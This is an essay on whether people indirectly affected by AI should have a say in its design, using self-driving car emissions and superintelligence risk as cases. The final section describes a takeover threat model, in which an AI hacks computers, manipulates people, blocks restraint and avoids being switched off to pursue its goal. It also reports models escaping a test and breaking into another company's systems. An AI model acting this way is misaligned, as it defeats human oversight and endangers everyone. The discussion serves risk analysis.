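# Giving a say to people whom AI affects indirectly

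## What a say is, and who is affected without using the system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can change the lives of people who never use it. Writers on computer ethics, economics and AI safety have asked whether such people should have a say in how developers design the system, and if so, how. An older version of this question appears in political theory, where the all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. With AI, the decision is often a design decision, meaning a choice by developers or owners that fixes how a system behaves. That choice applies to every copy of the system at once.

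The speed of a self-driving car is a small example. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises. Drivers used to be able to set its maximum speed. In the newer version, as Larry's World explains in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, the scroll wheel that controlled the maximum instead selects one of five modes: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Each mode determines the car's speed and other driving behavior, such as lane changing. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has no plans to restore the old setting. Many owners dislike this, partly because they still pay the speeding tickets. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, also holds drivers liable. Claims Journal (2025) quoted it as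 calling the human behind the wheel "fully responsible" when it asked Tesla about Mad Max mode.

The carmaker writes the driving modes, and the driver picks one and is responsible for that choice. Neither has to ask anyone else. But a faster car generally uses more energy, and much of the world's energy still produces emissions, whether from an exhaust pipe or a power station. Baum (2020) uses this trade-off in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that travelling faster is good for the people in the car, while travelling slower is good for "almost everyone else".

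### Direct and indirect stakeholders

The usual terms for these two groups, direct and indirect stakeholders, come from value sensitive design, a method for taking account of human values while building technology, which researchers have been developing since the mid-1990s. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines direct stakeholders as the people or organisations who interact directly with a computer system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as all the other parties whom its use affects. Designers often overlook indirect stakeholders. The paper gives the example of computerised medical records, whose designers thought about insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, but too little about the privacy of patients.

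In one of their projects, researchers put a large video screen in an office, showing the plaza outside in real time, to test whether it did people as much good as a window. Anyone who crossed the plaza appeared on the screen without knowing it, so the team surveyed 750 people there and interviewed 30 more at length. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether the picture went to a local office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see it. The team also put some of the same questions to participants who had sat in the office with the screen. Men in the plaza expressed more concern about where the images might go than men in the office did, while women gave similar answers in both places. At least among men, then, users' views were a poor guide to those of people outside the office. The study covered only one plaza, though, and its indirect stakeholders were unusually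 easy to find because they were walking past.

"Direct stakeholder" and "indirect stakeholder" describe roles, and the same person can hold both. An urban planner who runs a computer simulation of her own city is a direct stakeholder at work and an indirect one at home, where she lives with the resulting roads. A Tesla driver is a direct stakeholder in her own car and an indirect one in all other Teslas.

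It can be unclear whether someone "interacts directly" with a system, as when a child crosses the street in front of a driverless taxi. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines indirect stakeholders as those who never or rarely interact with the system as end-users, which would include the child. Someone on another continent whom the car affects only through the climate is an indirect stakeholder under any definition.

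A bigger difficulty is that, as Friedman and colleagues concede, one could probably claim every human being as an indirect stakeholder in some designs. Their rule of thumb is to prioritize people whom the system affects strongly, or large groups whom it affects somewhat. The 2017 survey adds that designers should justify whom they leave out as well as whom they include. This advice is sensible, but designers must still judge how strong an effect, or how large a group, is enough.

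Engineers have since adopted the terms. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes a procedure for companies, developed alongside P7000, a standards project of the engineers' association IEEE. Its direct stakeholders include organisations that buy a system as well as the people who use it, and its indirect stakeholders extend to nation states, future generations, animals and nature. A company must design its system in cooperation with representatives of both groups. Spiekermann and Winkler tried the method on a start-up offering medical consultations by video and identified 20 stakeholders, among them young doctors who did not yet have the reputation to earn a good rating on the service. Unlike young doctors, future generations and animals cannot be consulted and would need a proxy, someone who speaks for those who cannot take part.

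### A say and consideration

Once we know who is affected, we still have to decide what they should get. One option is consideration, which means that whoever decides weighs their interests, but they have no influence over the decision. Another is a say, which means they have some real influence, by vote, voice or representative. People who argue about indirectly affected groups often shift from one to the other, and much of the dispute depends on the difference.

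Having a say is different from having one's interests considered, and either can happen without the other. An engineer who lowers a car's default speed because she worries about flooding in Bangladesh has considered the people who live there without asking any of them. A citizen can vote on speed rules and lose to a majority that gave her interests no weight. The people in the plaza fall somewhere between. Researchers recorded their opinions, which is more than most indirect stakeholders get, but nothing obliged a future manufacturer of office screens to act on them.

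Outsiders sometimes try to get a say by going to a regulator. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) called on the European Commission and EU member states to reject two speed-related functions of Tesla's FSD before they discussed approving the system across the EU. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the US regulator is reviewing a petition about a fleet of roughly 1,000 driverless taxis. Both complaints concern speeding, and people who live beside a road can see that harm and name the company responsible. It is much harder to see how someone would petition about the way she is affected by warming from a fleet of cars in another country.

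Baum observes that an AI that counts the welfare of future generations could make the same decisions as one that follows the combined views of a society that includes them. For example, a car designed either way would save energy. For him, whether the designer includes future people at all can matter more than whether the designer counts their views or their welfare.

That seems right when the designer has judged their interests correctly. The case for a say is strongest when she has misjudged them, because the people affected by the mistake are often the first to notice it and have the best reason to complain. Some would argue that people have a right to a say even when it changes nothing, but that is a moral claim that needs separate support. People who are not yet born cannot speak for themselves, so others can only consider their interests or appoint a proxy.

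### Three choices that designers cannot avoid

Suppose a developer decides that society's views should guide the AI. Baum calls this approach social choice ethics. His objection is that society has no single combined view waiting for the AI to discover. What the AI finds will depend on three choices:

- **Standing:** whose views count? If a car learns how fast to drive from its occupants, they have standing and the rest of the world does not.
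- **Measurement:** how does the system find out each person's views? An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to want speed if the car records her driving, and may seem to want efficiency if it presents her with a questionnaire.
- **Aggregation:** how do many views become one decision? One person may hold that nobody should ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive, and the rule has to do something with both.

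Designers cannot hand these choices to the AI, because it would need a procedure for making them, which the designers would have to supply. Baum compares this to how women first got the vote in the United States and other countries, where men voted to give it to them.

A person can also have standing without having a say in the ordinary sense. A system that infers her values from data about her behaviour may count her views without her ever learning that anyone wanted to know them.

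Baum finds three reasons in the literature for consulting society. The one most relevant to outsiders is fairness, which he calls the procedural justification. It holds that individuals should have a say in decisions that affect them, as in the American slogan "no taxation without representation". Baum finds this argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought further. Yudkowsky wrote there that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

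Another reason is that designers may not want to make the ethical choices themselves. Many of them have little training or interest in ethics, and letting society decide sounds like a way to avoid it. Baum thinks designers can't avoid ethics this way, because deciding who has standing, how to measure their views and how to combine them already takes a great deal of ethical thought.

The remaining reason is the wisdom of crowds, the idea that many minds may produce better ethics than one. Baum points to a circularity in this, because "better" needs a standard. If the crowd supplies the standard, the claim is only that the crowd does well by its own standard. If the designer supplies it, she imposes her own ethical view, which the fairness argument was supposed to prevent. Baum also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that large parts of humanity could have "base or evil preferences".

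Of these reasons, only fairness gives an indirectly affected person a claim of her own. Designers' reluctance is about their own comfort. The wise-crowd argument gives a developer reason to hear from many different people, but no reason to find the rest once enough have been heard. Baum says the fairness argument may capture an admirable sentiment but gives weak support and limited guidance for designing AI, because designers still impose their own answers on the three choices and because giving everyone a say is often difficult or impossible. People could still have the claim if he is right on both points, but a developer who accepted it would know little about what to do next.

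### Serving the operator and serving society

AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

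They illustrate the gap with a developer called Mark, who builds a recommendation program to keep people engaged on a social network. The program increases political polarisation. If Mark finds out and changes nothing, the system is doing what he asked of it, and the failure is one of social alignment. If the polarisation dismays him, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the program too narrow a goal. The program and its effects on the country are the same in both cases, and only Mark's attitude differs. Better direct alignment therefore protects people outside the network only as far as the operator cares about them.

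Economists would call the polarisation an externality, or external cost: a cost that falls on people other than those who choose the action. *Aligned with Whom?* defines externalities by two absences, in that the people affected have not agreed and the beneficiary does not compensate them. The extra emissions of a fast car fit this definition. A car can take its passenger exactly where she wants to go, at exactly the speed she likes, and still impose them. (The paper treats the operator as a single party for simplicity. With FSD, the maker and the driver do not even agree with each other about who should control the speed.)

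Social alignment requires considering the people affected, but it is less clear that it requires giving them a say. *Aligned with Whom?* argues that a perfectly altruistic operator could, in principle, achieve it alone by carrying out society's preferences. But if she misreads those preferences, or if they change, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator", and the paper considers this a significant risk wherever no democratic process exists to correct her. This is probably the best argument for caring about a say even if one cares only about outcomes.

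Social alignment is also a weaker condition than it sounds. Because people disagree, Korinek and Balwit require an AI to respect only the partial ranking of choices on which society generally agrees. If people agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B compares with C, an AI that picks B when it could have picked A is misaligned. When only B and C are available, either choice satisfies the condition. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should not run people over. Whether it should save its passenger four minutes by emitting slightly more carbon looks much more like a choice between B and C, so a car that puts speed first might well count as socially aligned while its external costs continue.

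The paper predicts that agreement will shrink as the group gets larger, but it still identifies a few points of near-universal agreement worldwide, including that AI should be safe enough to avoid human extinction.

### Cars and superintelligence

The worry about extinction concerns a very different kind of system, a superintelligence (ASI), which would be an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Baum mentions both self-driving cars and an ASI that takes over the world as examples of AIs with global effects on huge numbers of people, most of whom may never interact with them.

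The cars and an ASI have little else in common. One fast trip does so little climate damage that nobody could identify its victim. The harm becomes serious only when a large fleet repeats it for years, which gives the manufacturer time to change its mind and send out a software update. An ASI might harm everyone at once because of a single decision about its goals, and if it had already taken control, there might be no chance to correct that decision. However, that harm is only a possibility, whereas the cars are already in use.

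A farmer who owns neither a car nor a computer still has a stake in both. A rule of thumb in value sensitive design is to consider indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected, and large groups who are somewhat affected. The farmer qualifies on both counts, because she belongs to a very large group whom cars affect somewhat, and an ASI could affect her as strongly as anyone alive.

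## How the programming of self-driving cars reaches the climate

Self-driving cars affect the climate mainly through the carbon dioxide (CO2) that their energy use releases. For a whole fleet, the yearly amount is the product of three quantities:

emissions = distance driven × energy used per kilometre × CO2 released per unit of energy

Programmers directly affect the energy used per kilometre through how the car accelerates, how fast it cruises and how much power its computers draw. They also affect the distance cars travel, because a car without a driver can travel empty and people tend to travel more when it is easier. The CO2 per unit of energy depends mostly on whether the car burns petrol or uses electricity, and on how power stations make that electricity.

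Researchers know a fair amount about how much energy self-driving cars use per kilometre, but much less about how far the cars will travel, which may matter more. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the effects of autonomous vehicles on whole transport systems as "far less certain and potentially much larger" than the effects on each vehicle's fuel efficiency.

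### Driving style

Baum writes that energy efficiency per mile can vary by 13% depending on how designers program the vehicle, and calls the difference enormous across a global fleet. The number comes from simulations that Avi Chaim Mersky and Constantine Samaras of Carnegie Mellon University published in 2016. According to the university's *Revamping EPA tests could lead manufacturers to design more fuel-efficient self-driving cars* (2016), fuel economy could improve by up to 10% or get worse by 3%, a range of 13 percentage points.

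Baum uses the number to illustrate a choice between travelling fast and travelling slowly, but Mersky and Samaras studied how an automated car follows another car, not how fast it cruises. They used the standard driving patterns with which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests fuel economy. A car uses less fuel on these patterns if it smooths out the small speed changes of the car ahead instead of copying them. In some simulations the car received information about what the lead car was doing, and the further ahead it could plan, the more fuel it saved. A car could do well on this measure at whatever cruising speed its owner chose.

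The range has also shrunk since. In *Corrigendum to 'Fuel economy testing of autonomous vehicles'*, Samaras and Mersky (2018) corrected errors in their implementation of two of the three following rules and reran one of the four test vehicles, a Toyota Camry, with four cylinders instead of six. The new range is from 3% worse to 5% better, so Baum's 13% becomes 8%.

The correction also changed the ranking of the rules for adaptive cruise control (ACC), which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. The original paper had favoured PlannedACC, but HeadwayACC beat it in the corrected results. HeadwayACC always improved fuel economy on the standard EPA patterns, while VelocityACC never did. Both rules now saved more fuel when the car kept a longer gap to the one in front, whereas the original paper had found that the gap made no difference.

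A journal accepted Baum's article in September 2017, before the correction came out, and his argument requires only that programming make some difference. But errors in two fairly simple rules doubled the apparent benefit, so the other figures in this field, most of which also come from simulations, should be treated with caution.

Three years later, Mersky (2021) gave a much wider range in *Near-Term Impacts of Automated Vehicle Technologies*, a paper for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, estimating that automation could raise fuel economy by up to 46% or lower it by up to 14%. The estimate covered many features that carmakers had introduced or might develop, so the range describes what was possible in 2021 rather than what any particular car did. Part of the spread came from regulation, since the test rules gave carmakers little reason to aim for higher fuel economy.

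More recent research concerns traffic lights, where cars waste energy by idling and then accelerating hard. Eco-driving means adjusting a car's speed to avoid this, for example by slowing early and arriving as the light turns green. Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, simulated about a million traffic scenarios at roughly 6,000 intersections in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. They trained the driving program by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward depended on the car's speed, whether it had stopped, and how much CO2 it emitted.

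The researchers had to decide how much each of these should count. They trained two versions for each type of intersection, one with a weight of 35 on stopping and the other with a weight of 10. For each scenario they kept whichever version emitted less, as long as just as many vehicles got through the intersection and traffic did not back up at the neighbouring ones. If neither version met those conditions, they used ordinary driving instead.

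In the simulations, emissions at the intersections fell by 11–22% when every car was eco-driving. When only 10% of cars were, the reduction was between a quarter and a half as large, partly because human drivers stuck behind the eco-driving cars drove more smoothly too. The software in one car therefore also reduces emissions from the cars around it, and people who live near the junction benefit even if they don't own or ride in a car.

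These results are simulated, and the percentages refer only to emissions at intersections with traffic lights. Earlier studies of eco-driving reported savings ranging from 2% to 56%. According to Air Quality News' *Research points the way towards slashing emissions at road junctions*, the researchers warn that smoother traffic could encourage more driving and offset some of the benefit.

### Speed

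None of these studies isolates cruising speed, which is what Baum's example is about. A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a passenger cares only about her time and her fuel bill, and that the car picks the speed at which the two together cost least. The cost of travelling one metre is then

C(v) = w/v + P·b·v²

where v is the speed, w is the value of her time per second, P is the price of a litre of fuel, and b·v² is the fuel that the car burns per metre to overcome air drag. Going faster reduces the time cost and raises the drag cost. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, so that −w/v² + 2Pbv = 0, which gives

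v* = (w / 2bP)^(1/3)

All the inputs here are assumptions. Time is worth $20 an hour, fuel costs $1 a litre, and b is 4.9×10⁻⁸ litres per metre for each (m/s)², which is about right for an ordinary petrol saloon whose engine turns a quarter of the fuel's energy into motion. Burning a litre releases 2.3 kg of CO2. If each tonne of CO2 does $200 of damage, the damage adds 46 cents to the real cost of a litre.

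| Costs that the car counts | Value of time | Cheapest speed | Drag fuel per 100 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger's time and fuel | $20 an hour | 138 km/h | 7.2 litres |
| The same, plus climate damage | $20 an hour | 122 km/h | 5.6 litres |
| Passenger's time and fuel | $10 an hour | 110 km/h | 4.6 litres |
| The same, plus climate damage | $10 an hour | 97 km/h | 3.5 litres |

Counting the climate damage lowers the cheapest speed by about 12% and the fuel used to overcome drag by about 22%. Over 100 km, a passenger whose time is worth $20 an hour arrives nearly six minutes later. She loses $1.94 in time and saves $1.61 in fuel, which leaves her 33 cents worse off, while everyone else avoids 74 cents of climate damage.

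The first few kilometres per hour of slowing down are cheaper still. Slowing from 138 to 130 km/h costs the passenger about 8 cents per 100 km and spares others about 39 cents of damage. The passenger loses little because her costs are lowest at 138 km/h and barely change near that speed.

How much slower the car should go depends on the figure of $200 per tonne of CO2. In 2023 the EPA put the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at about $190, so $200 is a reasonable central figure, but estimates vary widely. At $50 a tonne the cheapest speed would be 133 km/h, and at $1,000 it would be 93 km/h.

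The example also leaves out speed limits and the risk of accidents, which is a strong reason to slow down. On a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h, a law-abiding car carrying the $20 passenger would drive at the limit whether or not it took the climate into account. The disagreement between her and the rest of the world affects the car's speed only where limits are high, where the car ignores them, or where her time is worth less.

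She may mind an hour in the car less if it drives itself and she can read or sleep. If the amount she would pay to save an hour of travel falls from $20 to $10, she would be content at 110 km/h. Self-driving could therefore make people more patient with slow cars and more willing to take long trips.

The computers and sensors that drive the car use energy according to how long a trip takes, not how far it goes. Suppose they draw one kilowatt. In city traffic at 25 km/h, they would use 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per 100 km, perhaps a fifth of what an electric car needs to move, but at 100 km/h they would use only 1 kWh. So below a certain speed, driving more slowly no longer saves energy.

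### Empty miles

A private car normally moves only when someone wants to go somewhere in it, but a driverless taxi also drives around between customers and on its way to collect the next one. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such taxis in California and must report their mileage to the state every quarter. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) uses these reports to work out what the cars were doing from August 2023 to December 2025.

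In that time, Waymo's cars made 13.8 million trips and covered 86.3 million miles, but they carried a passenger for only 53.6% of that distance. They drove the other 40 million miles or so empty.

The share of miles driven with a passenger was 36% in the first month. It rose as the service grew, then settled between 55% and 57% from mid-2025. Over the same period, empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8. Waymo got better at reaching customers, since the share of miles spent driving to a pick-up slowly declined, but the share spent repositioning and waiting for a request showed no clear trend.

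Human ride-hail drivers do not do much better. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that they drive more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger. Waymo compares less favorably with a private car. Some of the waste also depends on how the cars are programmed. A company could program its cars to park sooner between trips, which would save energy but might make the next customer wait longer.

### Extra trips

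If travel becomes easier, people will probably do more of it. *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington. On average, the studies they pooled predicted that autonomous vehicles would raise the total distance driven by 5.95%. The increase was about 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for unshared ones.

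A 6% increase in distance driven would roughly cancel the savings from better driving. If a fleet achieves the full 5% improvement in fuel economy from the corrected Carnegie Mellon study but drives 5.95% further, it burns slightly more fuel than before. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) warns more generally that such rebound effects could offset or outweigh the direct savings.

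The increase could be much larger. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) reports Naz and Mattingly's warning that empty cars on their way to collect passengers could as much as double the distance a city's population drives in a day. Cheap, comfortable rides might also draw people away from trains or persuade them to move further from work.

In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* ("VMT" is vehicle miles travelled), Riggs (2026) disputes the 6%. He objects that the studies behind it rely mostly on simulations and on travel surveys from before ride-hailing was common. Many of the studies also assume that automation makes time in the car less of a burden, and Riggs argues that this builds the increase into the results. He points instead to Waymo's record, in which the empty share fell from about 63% to about 44%.

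His complaint about the method is fair, but the Waymo figures don't settle the question because they cover only how far the cars drove with and without passengers. The climate effect of a trip also depends on whether the passenger would otherwise have driven, taken the bus, walked or stayed at home, which the figures leave out. The share of driving done without passengers had been falling, but it has levelled off since mid-2025. For now, an increase in driving looks likely, but nobody has measured its size.

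### Electric fleets

Most of the older research assumed petrol cars, but Waymo's fleet is fully electric, which changes the results. An electric car has no exhaust, so its emissions depend on the power stations that charge it. Air drag is the same for both kinds of car, but an electric car recovers some energy when it brakes, so jerky driving wastes less.

Cheap electricity also weakens the passenger's own reason to slow down. If electricity costs 20 cents per kWh and the car turns 85% of it into motion, the passenger's cheapest speed in the speed example is about 172 km/h, though she might still slow down to avoid stopping to recharge. But an electric car does less harm per kilometre. At 120 km/h, overcoming drag for 100 km releases about 12.5 kg of CO2 in the petrol car and under 6 kg in the electric one, if the power stations emit 0.4 kg per kWh.

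Whether an electric driverless taxi reduces emissions overall depends on what it replaces. Nunes, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the energy impact of electric, autonomous taxis*, modelled this with data from one city. They estimated that an electric driverless taxi causes 159 grams of CO2 emissions per mile, including from making the car and producing its energy, compared with 238 for a hybrid taxi and 380 for a private petrol car.

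If the new taxis cost as much as today's and only replaced them, emissions fell by up to 33%. But if they were cheaper and the fleet grew to meet all the demand, total emissions rose. Most of the rise came from trips people would not otherwise have made, and the next largest share came from people who had been sharing private cars. Emissions rose even though a ride still cost more per mile than driving one's own car.

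Nunes and colleagues assumed that the taxis would be in use about 52% of the time, which is close to what Waymo has achieved. By their figures, a taxi emits 159 grams per mile driven. If it has a passenger for only 53.6% of its miles, as in Abdelhalim's mileage figures, it emits about 297 grams per mile with a passenger on board. That is 22% less than the private petrol car, compared with 58% less if the taxi drove no empty miles. A hybrid that its owner drives with no empty miles would emit less than the taxi.

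In the same model, cleaner electricity stops the expanded taxi fleet from adding to emissions once it brings each taxi down to about 91 grams per mile, or 105 if people spread their trips more evenly through the day. Nunes and colleagues used data from before 2021, and a fleet on mostly renewable power might already be below both thresholds. They also considered keeping the taxis in use 79–91% of the time or persuading enough strangers to share rides, but these alternatives look harder.

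Waymo has its own way of estimating its benefit. In Waymo's *Avoided Emissions Methodology*, the company sets the emissions of its cars to zero and assumes that each trip replaces the same trip with another ride-hailing service. It further assumes that the other service would have emitted exactly as much as California's target for the industry allows. The avoided emissions are therefore

avoided CO2 = target per passenger mile × miles of the trip × 1.5 passengers

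The target for 2026 is 161 grams, so a five-mile ride avoids about 1.2 kg. The target falls every year and reaches zero in 2030, when, by this method, a Waymo ride will avoid no emissions.

Like California's rule, the method counts only exhaust emissions, and Waymo buys renewable electricity or certificates for it where it can. But the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It treats every passenger as someone who would otherwise have taken another ride-hail car, including those who would have taken a train or stayed at home. California's target includes emissions from rival services' empty miles, while Waymo's empty miles count as zero-emission, like all its miles. Waymo's cars carried about 1.4 passengers per trip in Abdelhalim's data, and using that figure would lower the estimate by about 7%.

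Waymo argues that its figures may be too low outside California, where rival fleets are probably dirtier. That may be right for passengers who would otherwise have used a rival. But the method cannot show whether the service adds to traffic or reduces it, which matters most to people outside the car.

### What it amounts to per person

Suppose that the way companies program their cars changes the world's emissions by 0.3 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly a tenth of what passenger cars emit now. At $200 a tonne, the damage is $60 billion a year, or about $7 for each person alive. With the corrected 8% instead of a tenth, it would be about $6 each.

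The $7 is only an average. The damage falls mostly on people in hot or low-lying places who have little money to adapt, so a farmer on a flood plain could lose many times that amount while someone in a cool, rich country loses almost nothing. The $200 also includes harm that a tonne of CO2 will do over many decades, so some of the loss counted in each person's $7 will fall on people who are not yet born.

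The gains are much more concentrated than the damage. If the passenger in the speed example travels 15,000 km a year by motorway, driving at 138 km/h instead of 122 is worth about $50 a year to her. The extra speed does about $111 of damage a year, or roughly a millionth of a cent per person worldwide. With stakes that small, few people have much reason to take part in a decision about her car, even though the fleet as a whole may harm some of them badly.

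People outside the car can gain from automation too. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) suggests that moving trips into automated vehicles that operators maintain carefully and replace regularly could significantly improve safety, including for pedestrians. Streetsblog USA notes that older people, children and disabled people who cannot drive may get around more easily, which would also help the relatives who otherwise drive them. Cities may need less parking and could eventually use the land for something else.

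Other non-users lose in ways unrelated to the climate. If robotaxis draw passengers away from buses, transit agencies may run short of money, and people who rely on the bus could lose their service. Mattingly expects congestion to get worse in the Dallas–Fort Worth area unless policy shifts some trips to other times of day. The same person can easily both gain and lose, for instance by breathing cleaner air at the junction but waiting longer for the bus.

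### A car that learns from its occupants

Baum points out that a self-driving car needs default settings because occupants will sometimes neglect to choose a driving mode. An engineer who does not want to choose a speed for everyone might apply social choice principles and have the car learn from what people pick, then copy their tendencies when they don't choose. This method gives a say only to the people inside the car, although it seems modest and even democratic.

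The speed formula shows how a car that learns only from its passenger leaves out everyone else. The car's software can infer from the price of fuel and her choice of 138 km/h that she values her time at $20 an hour. Her choice does not reflect the 46 cents of climate damage per litre, because she does not pay it. Data from a million trips would make the estimate of her preferences very precise but would still provide no information about the people harmed by the emissions.

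Outsiders' interests can affect how the car drives only through the occupants' concern for them, and the software may model that concern incorrectly. Suppose a passenger also values her time at $20 an hour but chooses 122 km/h out of concern for the climate. A car programmed to assume that she cares only about time and money will estimate the value of her time at $13.70 an hour. If she later switches to an electric car that runs on clean power, the software might still drive her slowly, even though she no longer has a climate reason to go slowly.

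Baum also mentions the risk that some of the people a car learns from might train it to drive in especially dangerous ways. A system that learns only from people alive today could also favour fast, wasteful travel and leave future generations to deal with the results.

It is less clear whom a fleet of driverless taxis could learn from. Nobody was in the car for nearly half of Waymo's miles in California. The operator can set the driving style itself, and it has its own reason to hurry, because a car that finishes one trip sooner can start another.

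A designer could correct the speed by adding 46 cents a litre to the fuel cost in the car's software, much as a carbon price would. The software would then account for the harm to outsiders, but they would still have no say, because the designer would have chosen the figure of $200 a tonne without asking them.

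## How a superintelligent system could affect everyone at once

A few developers of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might make a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards, and it could harm people who had never heard of their company. By contrast, a carmaker whose software puts the wrong price on carbon can change the number in the next update. Researchers disagree about how likely an uncorrectable ASI mistake is, and some doubt that it could happen at all.

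### From a design decision to a takeover

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes cheap machines that can do almost all human work, including scientific research. Because that work includes AI research, early versions of an ASI might quickly build better ones, which could build better ones again. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. If one project achieved this first, its AI, or the people in charge of it, might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that they could decide the future for everybody.

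To use that lead, the AI would need computers, money, electricity and eventually factories or weapons. It might start online, by breaking into computers, earning money and persuading people to help. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that licences, liability and sanctions would do little by then, because they work only if the state can compel obedience. The AI might predict and block any attempt to restrain it, or manipulate people into going along with it.

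What happens next depends on the AI's goal. In a well-known thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, someone gives an ASI the goal of making paperclips, and it makes them out of everything it can get, including things that people need to live. It does this without malice, and it would not have to be conscious, although *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many people assume only a conscious AI could be a threat.

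Paperclips are a deliberately silly goal, but sensible goals lead to a similar problem. More computers, money and energy help with almost any task, and a system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. An AI that plans well enough could therefore have a reason to seek control, even if its designers never wanted it to. If it did, it would also affect people who don't use AI, because they depend on the same land, electricity and food as everyone else.

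Developers usually build a modern AI by training a large model on examples and rewards, rather than writing a goal into it the way Tesla writes a driving mode. The model may learn something other than what they intended. The design decisions that matter here are which behaviour to reward, how much testing is enough, and whether to continue when a test goes badly.

A superintelligent system could also take over while doing exactly what its owner wants. Baum notes that if one person builds an AI and decides its ethics alone, she is the only one with standing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that states seeking more international influence will be behind the most powerful AIs. People in other countries could then lose their freedom to a system that its owners considered perfectly aligned.

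### How likely a takeover is

Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so the argument rests mostly on reasoning about what one would do. Bostrom and colleagues openly assume that superintelligence could arrive this century and do not try to prove it.

The argument could fail in several ways. Progress might slow down before any intelligence explosion. Running experiments and building factories takes time however clever the planner is, and rival AIs of similar ability might limit what the leading one can do. Developers might also notice dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and learn to prevent it.

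Leading AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, but they do not yet have a reliable way to confirm what goals a model has learned. A sceptic who doubts every step towards harm can still end up with a risk of about 6%. She would reach that figure by giving a 50% chance to each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened: someone builds a superintelligence, it gets far ahead of everything else, its goal is harmful, and nobody stops it in time.

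Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade, though Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* also quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low. These are personal judgements, and people who choose to work on AI risk were probably more worried than average to begin with. Rose Hadshar, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero. That seems about right, and a risk too big to ignore is reason enough to ask for people's consent.

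### What each person has at stake

Suppose the risk is only 1%. There are about 8.2 billion people, so a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million expected deaths

Many experts suggest a 10% chance that a superintelligent system would kill everyone. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is 820 million expected deaths, compared with the roughly 60 million people who die in the world each year from all causes. The expected number is an average over the possible outcomes. Either nobody would die or everybody would, and if everybody did, there would be no later generations.

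For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death shortens life by nearly five months on average. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the risk costs each person over $100,000, whereas the programming of self-driving cars might cost her about $7 a year. A poorer country would use a much lower figure than $10 million, which reflects American incomes, but the gap would still be enormous. Almost everyone therefore has a reason to spend an afternoon on questions about an ASI, though hardly anyone has a reason to spend one on the default speed of a car.

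In one way it would also be easier to consult people about an ASI, because only a handful of companies are near the front of AI development, and each makes a few large decisions about what to train and release. The climate damage from cars, by contrast, comes from millions of trips and many software settings. But people would have to object before an ASI took control, because afterwards no institution could act on their complaints. Regulators, courts and voters usually learn about a problem only after it has appeared, as with the road-safety petitions about Tesla's robotaxis, which came after the cars were on the street.

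People might be able to recover from a less complete failure, so not every accident with a very capable AI would be permanent. Some of the risk has already arrived. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

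### Does imposing the risk require consent?

A doctor normally needs a patient's permission to operate, even if she is sure the operation will help. It seems to follow that a company needs permission before exposing people to a risk of death, especially when it hopes to profit. Bostrom and colleagues point out that everyone would bear the risk from a superintelligent system "whether or not they participate in or consent to the project". *Lecture I* (2024), on the power of algorithms over people, raises the questions of what could give AI companies democratic authority to pursue this technology and whether democratic societies want it.

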